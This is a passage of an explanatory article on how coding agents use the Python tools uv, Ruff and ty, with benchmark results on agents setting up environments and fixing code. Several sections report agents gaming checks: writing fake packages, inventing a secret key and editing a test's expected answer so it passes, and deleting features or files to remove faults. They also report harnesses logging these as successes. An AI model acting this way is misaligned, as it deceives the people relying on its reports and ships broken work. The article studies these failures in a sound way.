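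uv searches with PubGrub, an algorithm that began in the package manager for the programming language Dart. Suppose that `parcelrates` 4 has now come out. `labels` 5 works only with `parcelrates` 3, `tracking` 2 works only with `parcelrates` 4, and the older `tracking` 1 works with `parcelrates` 3. The search would go like this:

1. uv takes `labels` first, because it comes first in the file, and picks its newest version, 5. This adds the requirement for `parcelrates` 3.
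2. uv takes `tracking` and picks its newest version, 2. This adds the requirement for `parcelrates` 4.
3. No version of `parcelrates` meets both requirements. uv traces the conflict back to `labels` 5 and `tracking` 2, and records that these two can never go together.
4. uv returns to the point where it had chosen only `labels` 5. It tries `tracking` 1, which needs `parcelrates` 3.
5. uv picks the newest release of `parcelrates` 3 and goes on to ReportLab.

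An exact requirement, such as `labels==5`, would have moved `labels` ahead of packages with looser requirements. The order is otherwise fixed, so the same file and the same available packages produce the same result.

The record made in step 3 saves work in larger projects. According to pubgrub-rs' *Internals of the PubGrub algorithm*, the algorithm stores the root cause of each conflict before it goes back. If the shop had forty packages, uv would not have to retry `labels` 5 with `tracking` 2 for every combination of the other thirty-eight. Astral has also added its own rule for packages that keep blocking each other. After five conflicts, uv chooses the blocked package's version first.

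If `tracking` 1 did not exist, the conflict would lead back to the shop's own requirements and the search would fail. uv would then build an error message from the conflicts it had recorded. The message would list `labels`, `tracking` and `parcelrates` and the versions each one needs, which would give the model something specific to change.

A successful search shows only that the declared requirements fit together. `tracking` 1 may still lack a function that the shop's code calls. Package makers can also declare a requirement that is too strict, so uv lets a project override it. Astral's *Resolution* recommends this as a last resort for users who know that the packages work together. An agent could write the same override just to clear the error.

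### One lockfile for several platforms

The owner works on a Mac, while Codex Cloud might run the shop's tests on Linux. Some packages have different requirements on each, which they specify with conditions called markers, such as "only on Windows" or "only on Python 3.8 and earlier". A tool that reads the markers for one machine produces a list that may be wrong on another. pip now has an experimental command for writing lockfiles, but it guarantees the result only for the current platform and Python version, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Locking dependencies for PEP 723 single-file scripts in May 2026* (2026).

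uv resolves for all platforms at once. When a package has contradictory requirements under different markers, uv splits the search into branches and solves each one. Astral gives the example of NumPy, a package for numerical work, in a project that supports Python 3.8 and later. The lockfile lists NumPy 1.24.4 for Python 3.8, 2.0.2 for Python 3.9 and 2.2.0 for anything newer. Two programmers with the same lockfile can therefore have different versions of NumPy, but the file determines which one each of them gets.

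uv saves the result as `uv.lock`. A new release of ReportLab then changes nothing until someone asks for an upgrade, as Astral's *Locking and syncing* makes clear.

If the model adds a package directly to `pyproject.toml`, the next `uv run` updates the lockfile automatically. With the `--locked` option, uv stops with an error instead. This makes `--locked` a good choice for the last check before a person accepts the change, since it catches an agent that edited the project file without saving the matching lockfile.

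Only uv can read the format, but uv can export the list to `pylock.toml`, a newer format that several tools share. Astral keeps its own format because the shared one can't express everything uv does.

### Fetching Python

uv next needs a copy of Python that fits the project. It looks first at copies it has installed before and then at those already on the computer, and it downloads one only if none of them fits. Astral's *Python versions* explains that the downloads come from python-build-standalone, a project that Astral runs.

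The older tool pyenv compiles Python from source, which is slow and fails if the machine lacks a compiler or has the wrong system libraries. Astral avoids both problems by compiling Python in advance for many kinds of machine. It builds the libraries Python needs into the program and changes the program to find its files relative to its own folder, so the folder works wherever uv unpacks it. As a result, Astral's builds behave differently from an ordinary Python in a few ways.

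With uv, an agent on a bare cloud machine can install Python with one download instead of a compilation that might fail. Each release of uv has a fixed list of available Python versions, though, so a machine with an old uv may be unable to fetch the newest one.

### Installing from a shared cache

uv stores each package it downloads in a cache, a folder that all of a user's projects share. To install the package, it only has to make the files appear in the project's own environment, which is a folder named `.venv`. Copying thousands of files there would take time and fill the disk.

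Astral's *Settings* lists the ways uv can put cached packages into an environment. On macOS and Linux, uv normally makes clones, which behave like separate files but take up no extra space until someone changes them. On Windows, it makes hard links, which are second names for the same file. If an agent on Windows adds a debugging line to an installed package, and its editing tool overwrites the file in place, the change also appears in the cached copy and in every other project linked to it.

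Linking works only if the cache and the project are on the same file system, which usually means the same disk. Otherwise, uv copies the files, according to Astral's *Caching*. This can easily happen in a container whose cache is on a separate volume.

The cache is most useful on a machine that stays in use. A programmer with four agents working on four copies of the shop's code needs four environments but only one download of ReportLab, and all four agents can safely run uv at once. Astral advises against saving ready-made packages between runs on test servers that start empty each time, because downloading them again is often faster than restoring them from a saved cache.

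### What `uv run` does and leaves in place

`uv run` combines these steps. According to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What Happens When You Run `uv run`*, uv finds the project, chooses a Python, creates or reuses the environment, checks the lockfile, installs whatever is missing and then starts the command. The agent doesn't have to remember to activate the environment in each new shell.

By default, `uv run` installs missing packages but doesn't remove extra ones, which can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent is adding a QR code to each invoice and runs `uv pip install qrcode` to try the package. This installs `qrcode` in the environment without adding it to the project file. The new code imports it, `uv run pytest` passes, and the agent reports success. But on the next computer, the program fails at the import because `qrcode` isn't installed there.

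The correct command was `uv add qrcode`, which updates the project file, the lockfile and the environment together. An agent can catch the mistake with `uv run --exact pytest`, which removes everything the lockfile doesn't list before the tests start. For a quick experiment, `uv run --with qrcode` supplies the package for a single command. Astral's *Running commands in projects* adds that a version requested with `--with` takes effect even if it conflicts with the project's requirements, so a test that passes this way may still fail in the project's own environment.

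### Scripts that list their own packages

Agents also write many small programs that belong to no project. If the owner wants to know which colour of mug sold best, Codex might write a single file that reads a spreadsheet and prints the answer. The file can state its own needs in a comment at the top:

```python
# /// script
# requires-python = ">=3.12"
# dependencies = ["openpyxl"]
# [tool.uv]
# exclude-newer = "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z"
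# ///
```

Python ignores these lines because each starts with `#`, but uv reads them. When the agent calls `uv run colours.py`, uv builds a separate environment with openpyxl, a package for Excel files, and without the shop's own packages. *PEP 723* (Lev, 2023), one of Python's numbered design documents, proposed this format. Python's developers settled the proposal in January 2024.

uv doesn't lock a script unless someone asks. The command `uv lock --script colours.py` writes a lockfile next to it, but then there are two files to pass around. For most scripts the Python Developer Tooling Handbook prefers to state the versions of the main packages in the comment and add an `exclude-newer` date. uv then ignores everything uploaded after that date, so the script should get much the same packages next year.

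The forum post *In Praise of PEP 723* describes a programmer who had to repair an old script but had never written down what it needed. To rebuild a suitable environment, uv needed only five package names, a Python version and a cut-off date in January 2023.

### Speed, and who measured it

Astral advertises uv as 10 to 100 times faster than pip. The range is wide because the speedup depends heavily on what is already in the cache. Caching also affects Astral's comparison for `uv audit`, a command that checks a project's packages for known vulnerabilities. When Astral introduced the command, it put `uv audit` at 4 to 10 times the speed of the older pip-audit, but added in a footnote that pip-audit can be roughly as fast once its cache is full.

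CodSpeed, an outside company that measures software speed, tests changes to uv with benchmarks that Astral's developers wrote. Its results page *Add a reflink alias for the "clone" link mode* gives about 74 milliseconds for resolving Jupyter, a popular tool for data analysis, and about 0.49 seconds for Airflow, a much larger program for scheduling data jobs. These benchmarks cover only resolution, with the package information already on disk. An agent's first command on an empty machine also has to wait for downloads, and for a package as large as PyTorch, which is used to train AI models, that wait depends mainly on the connection.

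### What the lockfile makes repeatable

With the same lockfile, operating system, processor type and Python version, uv chooses the same version of every package. It also checks each downloaded file against its recorded checksum. Several things outside the lockfile can still change the resulting environment.

The Python version can also differ between machines. The shop's project accepts Python 3.11 or later, so the owner may have 3.11 and the cloud machine 3.13. A separate file, `.python-version`, can pin the exact version, and an agent trying to reproduce a bug should check whether the project has one.

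System libraries are harder to control. Most packages come as wheels, which are ready-to-install files. Some wheels contain compiled code that needs a minimum version of glibc, the basic C library on most Linux systems. uv's markers can't express this requirement, so a lockfile that appears to support two Linux machines may install on only one. A new setting lets a project state the oldest glibc it must support, but Astral still labels it a preview. Astral reports that questions about supported and unsupported environments are among the most common problems uv's users have. Programs that aren't Python packages, such as a database server, don't appear in the lockfile.

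If there is no suitable wheel, uv builds the package from its source code. The lockfile fixes the source but not the compiler, so the built package can differ between machines. In a worse case that Astral describes, package A requires version 2 of package B when uv first builds it, but building the same source on another machine produces a package that requires version 3 of B and a further package, C. The lockfile lists neither, so the installation fails. Astral knows of no major package that currently does this. A project can forbid source builds with the `no-build` setting, which also prevents a package from running its own code while uv installs it.

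uv doesn't install GPU drivers, which belong to the operating system. PyTorch comes in separate builds for CPUs and for each version of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia GPUs. uv can detect the driver and choose the matching build, but only through its `uv pip` commands. A normal project's lockfile can't adapt to the driver.

The last gap is network access. A lockfile lists where the packages are, but uv must still download any it hasn't cached, and the agent's sandbox may block the connection or lack the password for a company's private package store. The lockfile also doesn't cover anything the program fetches while it runs, so if the carrier raises its prices overnight, the mug shop's total will change even though the environment is identical.

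### How well agents set up environments

uv starts from what a project declares. Much of the difficulty for agents lies in projects that declare too little or the wrong thing, and researchers have built a series of benchmarks from such projects.

The first automatic tools read the code and listed the packages it needed. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) explains that this often failed because the tools computed the list only once, while many requirements appear only when an installation or a program breaks. An agent can read the error and try again. According to Matter's student report at Uppsala University, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), an agent called Repo2Run built a working environment in 86.0% of cases, compared with 6.0% for pipreqs, one of the older tools.

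In that evaluation, however, "working" meant only that pytest could find the tests. Repo2Run stopped at that point and didn't require them to pass or even run. Before using Repo2Run for comparison, *EnvPilot* (2026) changed it to run the tests.

EnvBench and SetupBench, both from 2025, gave researchers shared tasks. EnvBench, by Eliseeva and colleagues, covers 329 Python projects, along with projects in languages that run on the Java platform. Matter reports that a fixed script had a failure rate of 28.57% on the Python projects, compared with 5.78% for an agent using GPT-4o, but that the script did better on the Java-platform projects. The other 94% of the Python projects did not necessarily work, because EnvBench looked for missing packages with Pyright, a type checker, without running the code. A later project, SetupX, found that 90% of projects passed this kind of check but only 38% passed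 when it imported the packages.

SetupBench, by Arora and colleagues, was stricter in this respect. According to *DeployBench* (2026), the agent starts in a bare Linux sandbox, and a fixed command determines whether the setup worked.

GPT-4o is now a very old model, and newer systems do much better. *SetupX* (2026) used 100 of EnvBench's 329 projects and classed 44 as easy, 37 as medium and 19 as hard. Its agent keeps notes on how it repaired earlier setups, and two other agents debate whether the result is sound. Matter reports that it succeeded on 92% of the projects, compared with 73% for Claude Code. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Its highest level of success requires the project's main program to run, which is closer to what a user wants. On four public benchmarks, its agent set up between 11 and 30 projects that no earlier method had managed.

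DeployBench is more demanding. Agents must set up the code behind a research paper well enough to run one of the paper's experiments, and a hidden program checks the result. Of 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent stopped too early, after checks that didn't cover the task. uv can't prevent these failures, because the agent ran too few commands, even if all of them worked.

It is difficult to estimate how many of the other failures uv could prevent. DeployBench attributes the general difficulty of setup to system libraries, GPU drivers and packages whose versions have drifted. uv is a good remedy for version drift if the project has a lockfile or someone can guess a suitable cut-off date, but it does little about system libraries or GPU drivers. None of these results shows how many more projects an agent would set up with uv than with pip, because the benchmarks compare agents with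 each other. A proper test would give the same agent the same projects twice and change only the installer.

### Whether other people can run what agents write

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) studied new projects instead of existing ones. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini agent 100 tasks each, with 40 in Python, 35 in JavaScript and 25 in Java. Each prompt asked for complete code, a full list of packages with versions, and instructions. They then installed only the listed packages on a clean Ubuntu machine and ran the code. They counted a project as a failure if it needed any repair.

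Of the 300 projects, 205 ran, or 68.3%. Python did far better than the average:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 60.0% |

Missing packages caused only 10.5% of the failures, or about ten projects across all three languages, although the paper's title suggests a problem with dependencies. Most of the rest came from faults in the code, such as bad syntax or a wrong file path. uv could have prevented at most a handful of the failures, because it can't correct a wrong file path and doesn't manage JavaScript or Java packages. If an agent adds its packages with `uv add` and tests with `uv run --exact`, a missing Python package shows up before the agent hands over its work. The agents date from 2025, so current ones probably make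 fewer of these mistakes.

Vangala and colleagues put more weight on the finding that the projects typically declared 3 packages but loaded an average of 37 when they ran. They call this a hidden complexity that makes the code nearly impossible to reproduce without long debugging. That seems too strong, because an installer fetches the indirect packages automatically, and most of the Python projects ran at the first attempt. The gap matters more over time, because a project that fixes the versions of only its 3 declared packages can still get different versions of the other 34 from one month to the next. A lockfile would fix the versions of all 37.

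### Agents that make up a missing package

In his own experiments, Matter built four small projects that each needed a package the agent could not get, for example because it was on a private server. This made a correct setup impossible, so the tests could pass only if the agent cheated by writing a fake package or changing the tests.

The agents usually cheated. With SetupX and the model Qwen3.5 Plus, all 16 runs without a rule against it produced a fake. When Matter clearly banned fakes in the prompt, 15 of 24 runs still produced one. In a real project with an extra security check, the agent invented a secret key, wrote a package that returned it and changed the expected answer in the test to match. Both SetupX and Repo2Run recorded most of the fakes as successes.

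Matter got better results with a simple agent he wrote himself, which had the same kind of ban but also a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor the newer GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in any of 16 runs. The samples are small, and Matter designed the tasks to tempt the agent, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. But the results suggest that an agent needs an acceptable way to stop when it can't complete a task.

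uv would make this kind of cheating more visible without stopping it. If the project file lists the missing package, `uv run pytest` fails before the tests start, because uv can't install what the file demands. The agent would have to delete the requirement, point it at the fake package or tell uv to skip the installation. The first two leave a trace in the project file, where a reviewer can see it.

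### Invented names and malicious packages

A model can also write a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. If the name is unclaimed, uv reports that it can't find the package and installs nothing. But anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name on PyPI, the public repository from which uv and pip download Python packages by default. An attacker who notices that models often invent a name such as `pdf-invoice-tools` can publish malware under that name, and uv would install it like any other package.

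PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that most malware there arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. But in March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of two established packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Users who entered the correct name could still get the malware, which ran during installation and stole passwords and keys.

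PyPI blocked the bad LiteLLM versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after their upload, and the bad Telnyx version after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The LiteLLM versions had more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Projects with an older lockfile would have kept the safe version.

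But a matching checksum doesn't make a file safe. If an agent adds a malicious package with `uv add`, uv records the malware's checksum and will install the same malware wherever the lockfile is used. This can continue after PyPI blocks the release, because PyPI removes the entry from its index but normally leaves the file in storage, and a uv lockfile points straight to the file.

To close this gap, Astral has added a check that compares the lockfile with a public list of known malware before anything is installed. In a trial described in Classmethod's *uvでPythonパッケージの脆弱性監査(uv audit)とマルウェアチェック(UV_MALWARE_CHECK)を試してみた*, the check found the malicious Telnyx release in a lockfile and stopped the installation. Users have to turn the check on, and it can't find malware that nobody has reported.

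With `exclude-newer = "3 days"`, uv ignores any file uploaded less than three days ago, a practice known as a cooldown. This would have kept out both the LiteLLM and the Telnyx malware with days to spare. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, says that most malicious packages reach the public list within three days. uv has no cooldown by default, and PyPI recommends setting one for the whole computer so that it also applies when an agent runs uv.

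A cooldown doesn't stop malware that goes unnoticed for longer than the cooldown lasts, and an attacker who has registered an invented name can wait for it to pass. It also doesn't apply to packages that uv fetches directly from a Git repository. A separate safeguard, on by default, protects companies with private packages. uv uses only the first package store that contains a given name, so an attacker can't substitute a public package with the same name as a private one, as long as the private store comes first.

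Waiting also delays security fixes, which is its main drawback. The blogger alexsavio, in *dependency cooldown considered harmful*, argues that this is a bad trade because the delay to every fix is certain, while an attack may never happen. Exceptions for urgent fixes answer much of this objection. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose package upgrades, skip the cooldown for security updates by default, and uv lets the user exempt a single package.

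An agent may not realise that it needs the exception. Suppose a computer has a three-day cooldown, and the owner asks Codex to install the security fix in `parcelrates` 3.0.1 on the day it comes out. uv treats the new version as if it didn't exist, and Astral has deliberately kept the cooldown out of the error message. The model could easily conclude that the owner has the version number wrong.

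## How Ruff finds and fixes faults in an agent's code

Ruff never runs the code, so it doesn't need the environment that uv builds. An agent can use Ruff even on a machine where many of a project's packages are missing.

### From a file to a list of diagnostics

The command `ruff check` first parses each file into a syntax tree, a data structure that represents the code's grammar. For example, the line `total = quantity * price` becomes an assignment, with the name `total` on one side and the multiplication of `quantity` and `price` on the other. Ruff also records where the file defines and uses each name.

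Ruff then applies its rules to the tree. Each rule covers one kind of fault and has a code, such as F401 for imported names that the rest of the file never uses. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* explains that the letters show where the rule came from, and F stands for an older checker called Pyflakes. For each match, Ruff prints a diagnostic with the code, the position and a short message. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed Ruff on 1,000 GitHub projects in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* and found that it typically finished within a second, which is fast enough for an agent to run it after every edit.

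Developers choose a project's rules in `pyproject.toml`, one by one or in groups. Otherwise, Ruff uses its default set. In July 2026 that set grew from 59 rules to 413, out of 968 in all, according to Astral's *Ruff v0.16.0*. Willison noticed the change two days later, when the automatic checks on his projects started to fail because he hadn't pinned the version of Ruff they used (Willison 2026, *Ruff v0.16.0*).

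Ruff's output is repeatable only if its version stays the same. `uvx ruff` can fetch a newer version than the rest of the team uses. If the project lists Ruff among its dependencies, `uv run ruff` uses the version in the lockfile.

### A faulty refund function

Suppose Codex writes this function to record the mug shop's refunds:

```python
import re

def record_refund(quantity, price, refunds=[]):
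    total = quantity * price
    refunds.append(totl)
    return refunds
```

With the rule groups F and B switched on, Ruff finds four faults. In its concise format, the diagnostics look like this:

```
refunds.py:1:8: F401 [*] `re` imported but unused
refunds.py:4:44: B006 Do not use mutable data structures for argument defaults
refunds.py:5:5: F841 Local variable `total` is assigned to but never used
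refunds.py:6:20: F821 Undefined name `totl`
```

The numbers after the file name are the line and column. The asterisk marks the only fault here that `ruff check --fix` repairs by default.

B006 concerns the empty list in the function's first line. Python creates that list once and reuses it, so every call that doesn't supply its own list adds to the same one, and the second customer's record would include the first customer's refund. The last two diagnostics both result from misspelling `total` as `totl`, which leaves `totl` undefined and `total` unused.

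The corrected version is:

```python
def record_refund(quantity, price, refunds=None):
    if refunds is None:
        refunds = []
    total = quantity * price
    refunds.append(total)
    return refunds
```

Ruff reports no problems in this version. But Ruff doesn't check types, so if the clerk's "3" still arrives as text, a refund for three mugs at €5 will still come out as 33333.

### Safe and unsafe fixes

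Astral labels each automatic fix as safe or unsafe. A safe fix should not change the program's behaviour, and it removes a comment only when deleting the whole statement that contains the comment. An unsafe fix might change what the program does, so Ruff applies it only if the user adds the `--unsafe-fixes` flag.

Some unsafe fixes are useful. The expression `list(orders)[0]` builds a whole list just to read the first item, and Ruff can replace it with `next(iter(orders))`, which reads only that item. In Astral's example with 100 million numbers, this cuts the time from 1.69 seconds to 71 billionths of a second. But if there are no orders, the old code raises an `IndexError` and the new code raises a `StopIteration`, so a program that catches only `IndexError` would now crash.

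In the refund function, `--unsafe-fixes` would remove the unused variable `total` and leave the misspelling in place. A model that reads the two diagnostics together can work out the right repair. It can also add `--diff`, listed in The Coatless Professor's *ruff cheatsheet*, to preview Ruff's changes without saving them.

### Why a fixed layout makes smaller diffs

The formatter, `ruff format`, also parses the file, then rewrites the code with its own indentation, quotation marks and line breaks, largely ignoring the original layout.

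This helps because a language model often rewrites a whole function to change one line. If the new copy has single quotes where the old one had double quotes, the diff marks all of those lines as changed. If both versions have been through the formatter, the diff shows only the real change. When a list is too long for one line, Ruff also puts each item on its own line, with a comma after the last. If the shop adds a country to a list like this, the diff shows one new line.

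This works only if the project already uses the formatter. If an agent formats an old file for the first time while fixing a bug, the layout changes can make the fix hard to find. Upgrading Ruff can cause a milder form of the same problem because Astral sometimes revises the layout, as it did in *Ruff v0.15.0*. It is best to make either kind of layout change separately from other edits.

### What the rules can and cannot catch

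Yang, Zhang and colleagues sorted 863 Ruff rules by purpose. About 17% of the rules cover wrong syntax (35), misused names and objects (78), or contradictory logic (35). The rest cover style (213) and good practice (502), although some good-practice rules also prevent bugs.

| Fault in the shop's code | Does Ruff report it? |
|---|---|
| `totl` instead of `total`, on a line no test runs | Yes |
| `if paid and not paid:`, which is never true | Yes, if the project selects the rule |
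| One list shared between calls | Yes, if the project selects the rule |
| A quantity that arrives as text | No, the project needs a type checker or a test |
| A call to `get_rate`, which `parcelrates` 3 no longer has | No, Ruff doesn't look inside installed packages |
| Postage divided by 10 instead of 100 | No, the project needs a test |
| Checkout code that bypasses the shop's own postage function | Only if the project sets up a rule for it |

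Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested the limits of such rules by planting 31 defects in proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Seven of the defects were in Python, and Ruff caught none of them without project-specific rules. Most of the 31 broke a rule specific to their project, such as a ban on importing web code into the part that handles data. But one of the Python changes left four function calls broken, and the older linter Pylint found all four. Yang, Zhang and colleagues counted 143 rules for misused objects in Pylint and 78 in Ruff.

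### SWE-agent's lint-checked editor

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (*SWE-agent*, 2024) tested whether a linter could help an agent while it edited code. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a command that replaced a range of lines and ran a linter on the result. The editor discarded any edit that introduced a serious error, such as broken indentation. The model then received the error message, with the code before and after the edit, and had to try again.

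The agent solved 18.0% of 300 bug reports from real Python projects with this editor, and 15.0% when the editor had no linter. It solved 10.3% without the edit command, when it had to rewrite whole files or use text-replacement commands.

The linter accounts for 9 of the additional tasks solved, out of 300 attempted (54 against 45). That difference is small enough to be chance, especially since the researchers found that the same task could succeed in one run and fail in another. Still, bad edits were a problem for GPT-4 Turbo. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

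Newer agents often do without a special editor. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent, gives the model only a shell. *Lita* (2025) compared several sets of tools and found that strong models could do even better with only a terminal, while weaker ones still needed editing and reasoning tools. Neither paper repeats the comparison with and without a linter. But if strong models can manage without a special editor, one that rejects broken indentation probably helps less than it used to.

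### Lint messages as feedback for newer models

Models are good at clearing lint warnings. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) sent warnings about generated code back to the models that wrote it. Issues with coding conventions fell from at least 84% to between 11% and 33%, though the models introduced some new ones, most often badly named variables and stray spaces. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found something similar with a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Compiler messages raised the share of programs that compiled by 5 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model, but brought the programs hardly any closer to the correct solutions.

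Removing warnings can also break a working program. In *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to clear the linter's alerts from 13,061 short programs that passed their tests, without changing what the programs did. After GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, edited the programs, only 68.3% still passed. In those, it had removed about 90% of the alerts. When the researchers asked for a clean-up without listing the alerts, 95.4% still passed. Most of the broken programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. Three rounds of lint feedback removed more alerts but left slightly fewer programs working.

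Automatic fixers also broke some programs. Deng and colleagues ran `ruff --fix` on Python code and comparable tools on C++ and Java, and 76.3% of the programs still passed afterwards. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for Ruff.

This was a harsh test, because the programs already worked and an edit could only preserve their behaviour or make it worse. In the main test, the models also had only one attempt and could not run anything. An agent that runs pytest after each clean-up would catch many of the failures. The results are still a good reason not to ask an agent to clear every warning in old, working code.

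*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that Ruff did not help a model fix bugs in a program's logic. When Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed its own solutions to a fixed set of coding tasks, including Ruff's output in the review did not help it solve more of them. With test results instead, it solved slightly more, at about 40% of the cost. The gain in solved tasks comes from a single run and may be chance, and the model dates from 2025. But the bugs were ones that appear only when the code runs, so Ruff had nothing to report.

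Wynter's results are much more favourable to static checks. Three Claude models, including the recent Fable 5.1, tried to repair the planted defects, first alone and then with findings from a commercial checker that knew each project's rules. Each finding gave a fault's location and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the new feature.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature deleted alone | Feature deleted with findings |
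|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 runs | 7 of 125 runs |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 runs | 2 of 125 runs |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 runs | 0 of 125 runs |

The number of deletions fell because the checker also reported missing files. When Wynter turned that check off, Fable deleted the feature in 17 runs and Sonnet in 29. Deleting a file is an easy way to remove the fault in it, and Ruff doesn't report that the file is missing.

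Incomplete findings can also mislead a model. In one change with four broken calls, the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had fixed all four calls every time without the checker.

Wynter's company sells the checker, and the comparison favours it in some ways. The agents given its findings had different instructions and could take a second pass, and no agent could compile code or run tests. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. The models could make most of these repairs once they knew which rule the code broke and where. A general linter such as Ruff helps a strong model less, because the model already knows most of Ruff's rules.

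### Lint rules that contain repair instructions

OpenAI was already writing project-specific rules for Codex before it agreed to buy Astral. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex over five months. The code is organized in layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and each layer may depend on others in only one direction. Custom linters, also written by Codex, enforce these dependency rules, along with naming rules and limits on file size.

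Since the team controls the error messages, it uses them to tell the agent how to repair a fault just when the agent needs to know. An ordinary linter might report that a screen imports a database module. A custom message could add an instruction to move the query into the service layer and call it from there.

Lopopolo's team first tried putting all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up context needed for the task and soon went out of date, so the team cut it to about 100 lines that mostly point to other documents. The team now turns a written rule into code when documentation isn't enough. A lint rule takes up no space in the context until the model breaks it.

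Lopopolo doesn't compare these messages with ordinary ones, so their effect is unknown. They probably weren't Ruff rules, since the post mentions a library for TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. But Ruff's settings allow a simple version. Suppose the mug shop now gets all its postage prices through one function of its own, `postage_price`. The owner could add this to `pyproject.toml`:

```toml
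[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.per-file-ignores]
"postage.py" = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"parcelrates.quote".msg = "This returns cents. Call postage_price() instead."
```

If an agent later calls `parcelrates.quote` in the checkout code, Ruff reports the call and prints the owner's advice. Only `postage.py` may call it directly.

### Settings that get in an agent's way

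Agents often make a change in several edits. A model might add `import csv` in one edit and the code that uses it in the next. If the harness runs `ruff check --fix` in between, Ruff deletes the import because nothing uses it yet. The new code then fails with an undefined name, and the model has to add the import again. The setting `unfixable = ["F401"]` keeps the warning but stops the deletion. The harness can instead run the fixes once, at the end of the task.

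In an old project that has never used Ruff, the first check can produce thousands of messages, and the full format prints some of the code with each one. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues point out that irrelevant text, which people can skip, may distract a model. To shorten the output, an agent can check only the files it has changed and ask for the concise format, or use `--statistics` to get only a count for each rule. The agent can also leave layout to the formatter, which corrects it without sending the model any messages.

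More messages may also lead to more mistakes. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, 82.1% of programs with a single alert still worked after GPT-5.4-mini had edited them, compared with 63.9% of those with more than ten. Programs with many alerts may have been harder to edit anyway, but the model also had more reasons to rewrite code that worked.

Astral recommends starting with a small set of rules and adding one group at a time. The setting `ALL` turns on nearly every rule, including new ones after each upgrade. One of these rules forbids `assert`, the statement that pytest tests rely on, so Ruff would flag the shop's test `assert line_total(3, 5) == 15`. An agent told to clear every message might silence the rule with a comment or rewrite a good test.

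## How ty finds errors before the code runs

ty works out what kind of value each expression produces, which lets it catch the quantity stored as text that caused the 33333 invoices. It checks the whole project and the packages the project calls, so unlike Ruff, it needs the environment that uv builds. If ReportLab is missing, ty reports that it can't find the import, and it can't work out what kind of value any ReportLab call returns.

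### Following a value through the code

Before the fix, the mug shop's refund code might have looked like this:

```python
def refund(price: int) -> int:
    returned = input("Mugs returned: ")
    return line_total(returned, price)
```

`returned` has no annotation, but ty can infer its type. ty comes with annotations for Python's standard library, which say that `input` returns a `str`, Python's type for text. The first parameter of `line_total` is annotated as `int`, so ty reports an error on the last line, where it found `str` instead of `int`.

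Some faults don't need annotations at all. ty caught the leftover call to `get_rate` just by looking inside the installed `parcelrates` package.

### Unknown types

A project can add annotations to one function at a time. *Type system concepts*, in the Python typing documentation, calls this gradual typing. The checker looks for errors in the parts of a program whose types it can determine and accepts the rest. A programmer can mark a value's type as unknown with the annotation `Any`. When ty can't work out a type, it treats the value the same way but displays the type as `Unknown`, according to Astral's *Typing FAQ*.

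A checker should report an operation on an unknown value only if no possible type would make the operation valid. Suppose `line_total` had no annotations:

```python
def line_total(quantity, price):
    return quantity * price
```

`quantity` could be a number, which would make the multiplication correct, or text, which would make the call from the refund code correct. ty reports nothing, and the refund comes out as 33333.

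The annotation `object` looks similar to `Any` but has almost the opposite effect. It covers every Python value, so a checker allows only operations that work on all of them, which rules out multiplication. AI models can confuse the two. *Python Typing Survey 2026* (Wiltz, 2026), which reports Meta's yearly survey of Python developers, quotes one respondent who complained that AI "often gets lazy" and writes `object` everywhere.

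ty 1.0 closes one gap in unannotated code. If the shop had a function `ask_quantity()` that returned whatever the clerk typed, ty would now infer from its body that it returns text. francoistonic (2026), in *ty 1.0 est disponible*, lists this as new default behaviour. In a test of version 0.0.107, released on 18 November, エンジニアノート's *【Python】ty vs Pyrefly 実測比較* (2026) still got `Unknown` for such functions. A project whose lockfile holds the older version could therefore miss an error that the new one reports. But the body of `line_total` works with both numbers and text, so only an annotation can rule one of them out.

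According to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How do mypy, pyright, and ty compare?*, the older checker mypy skips the bodies of functions that have no annotations by default, so it misses even obvious errors there. ty checks those bodies but doesn't report the missing annotations. To have an agent add them, a project can turn on Ruff's ANN rules, which report each function parameter or return value that lacks an annotation.

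### Types as sets of values

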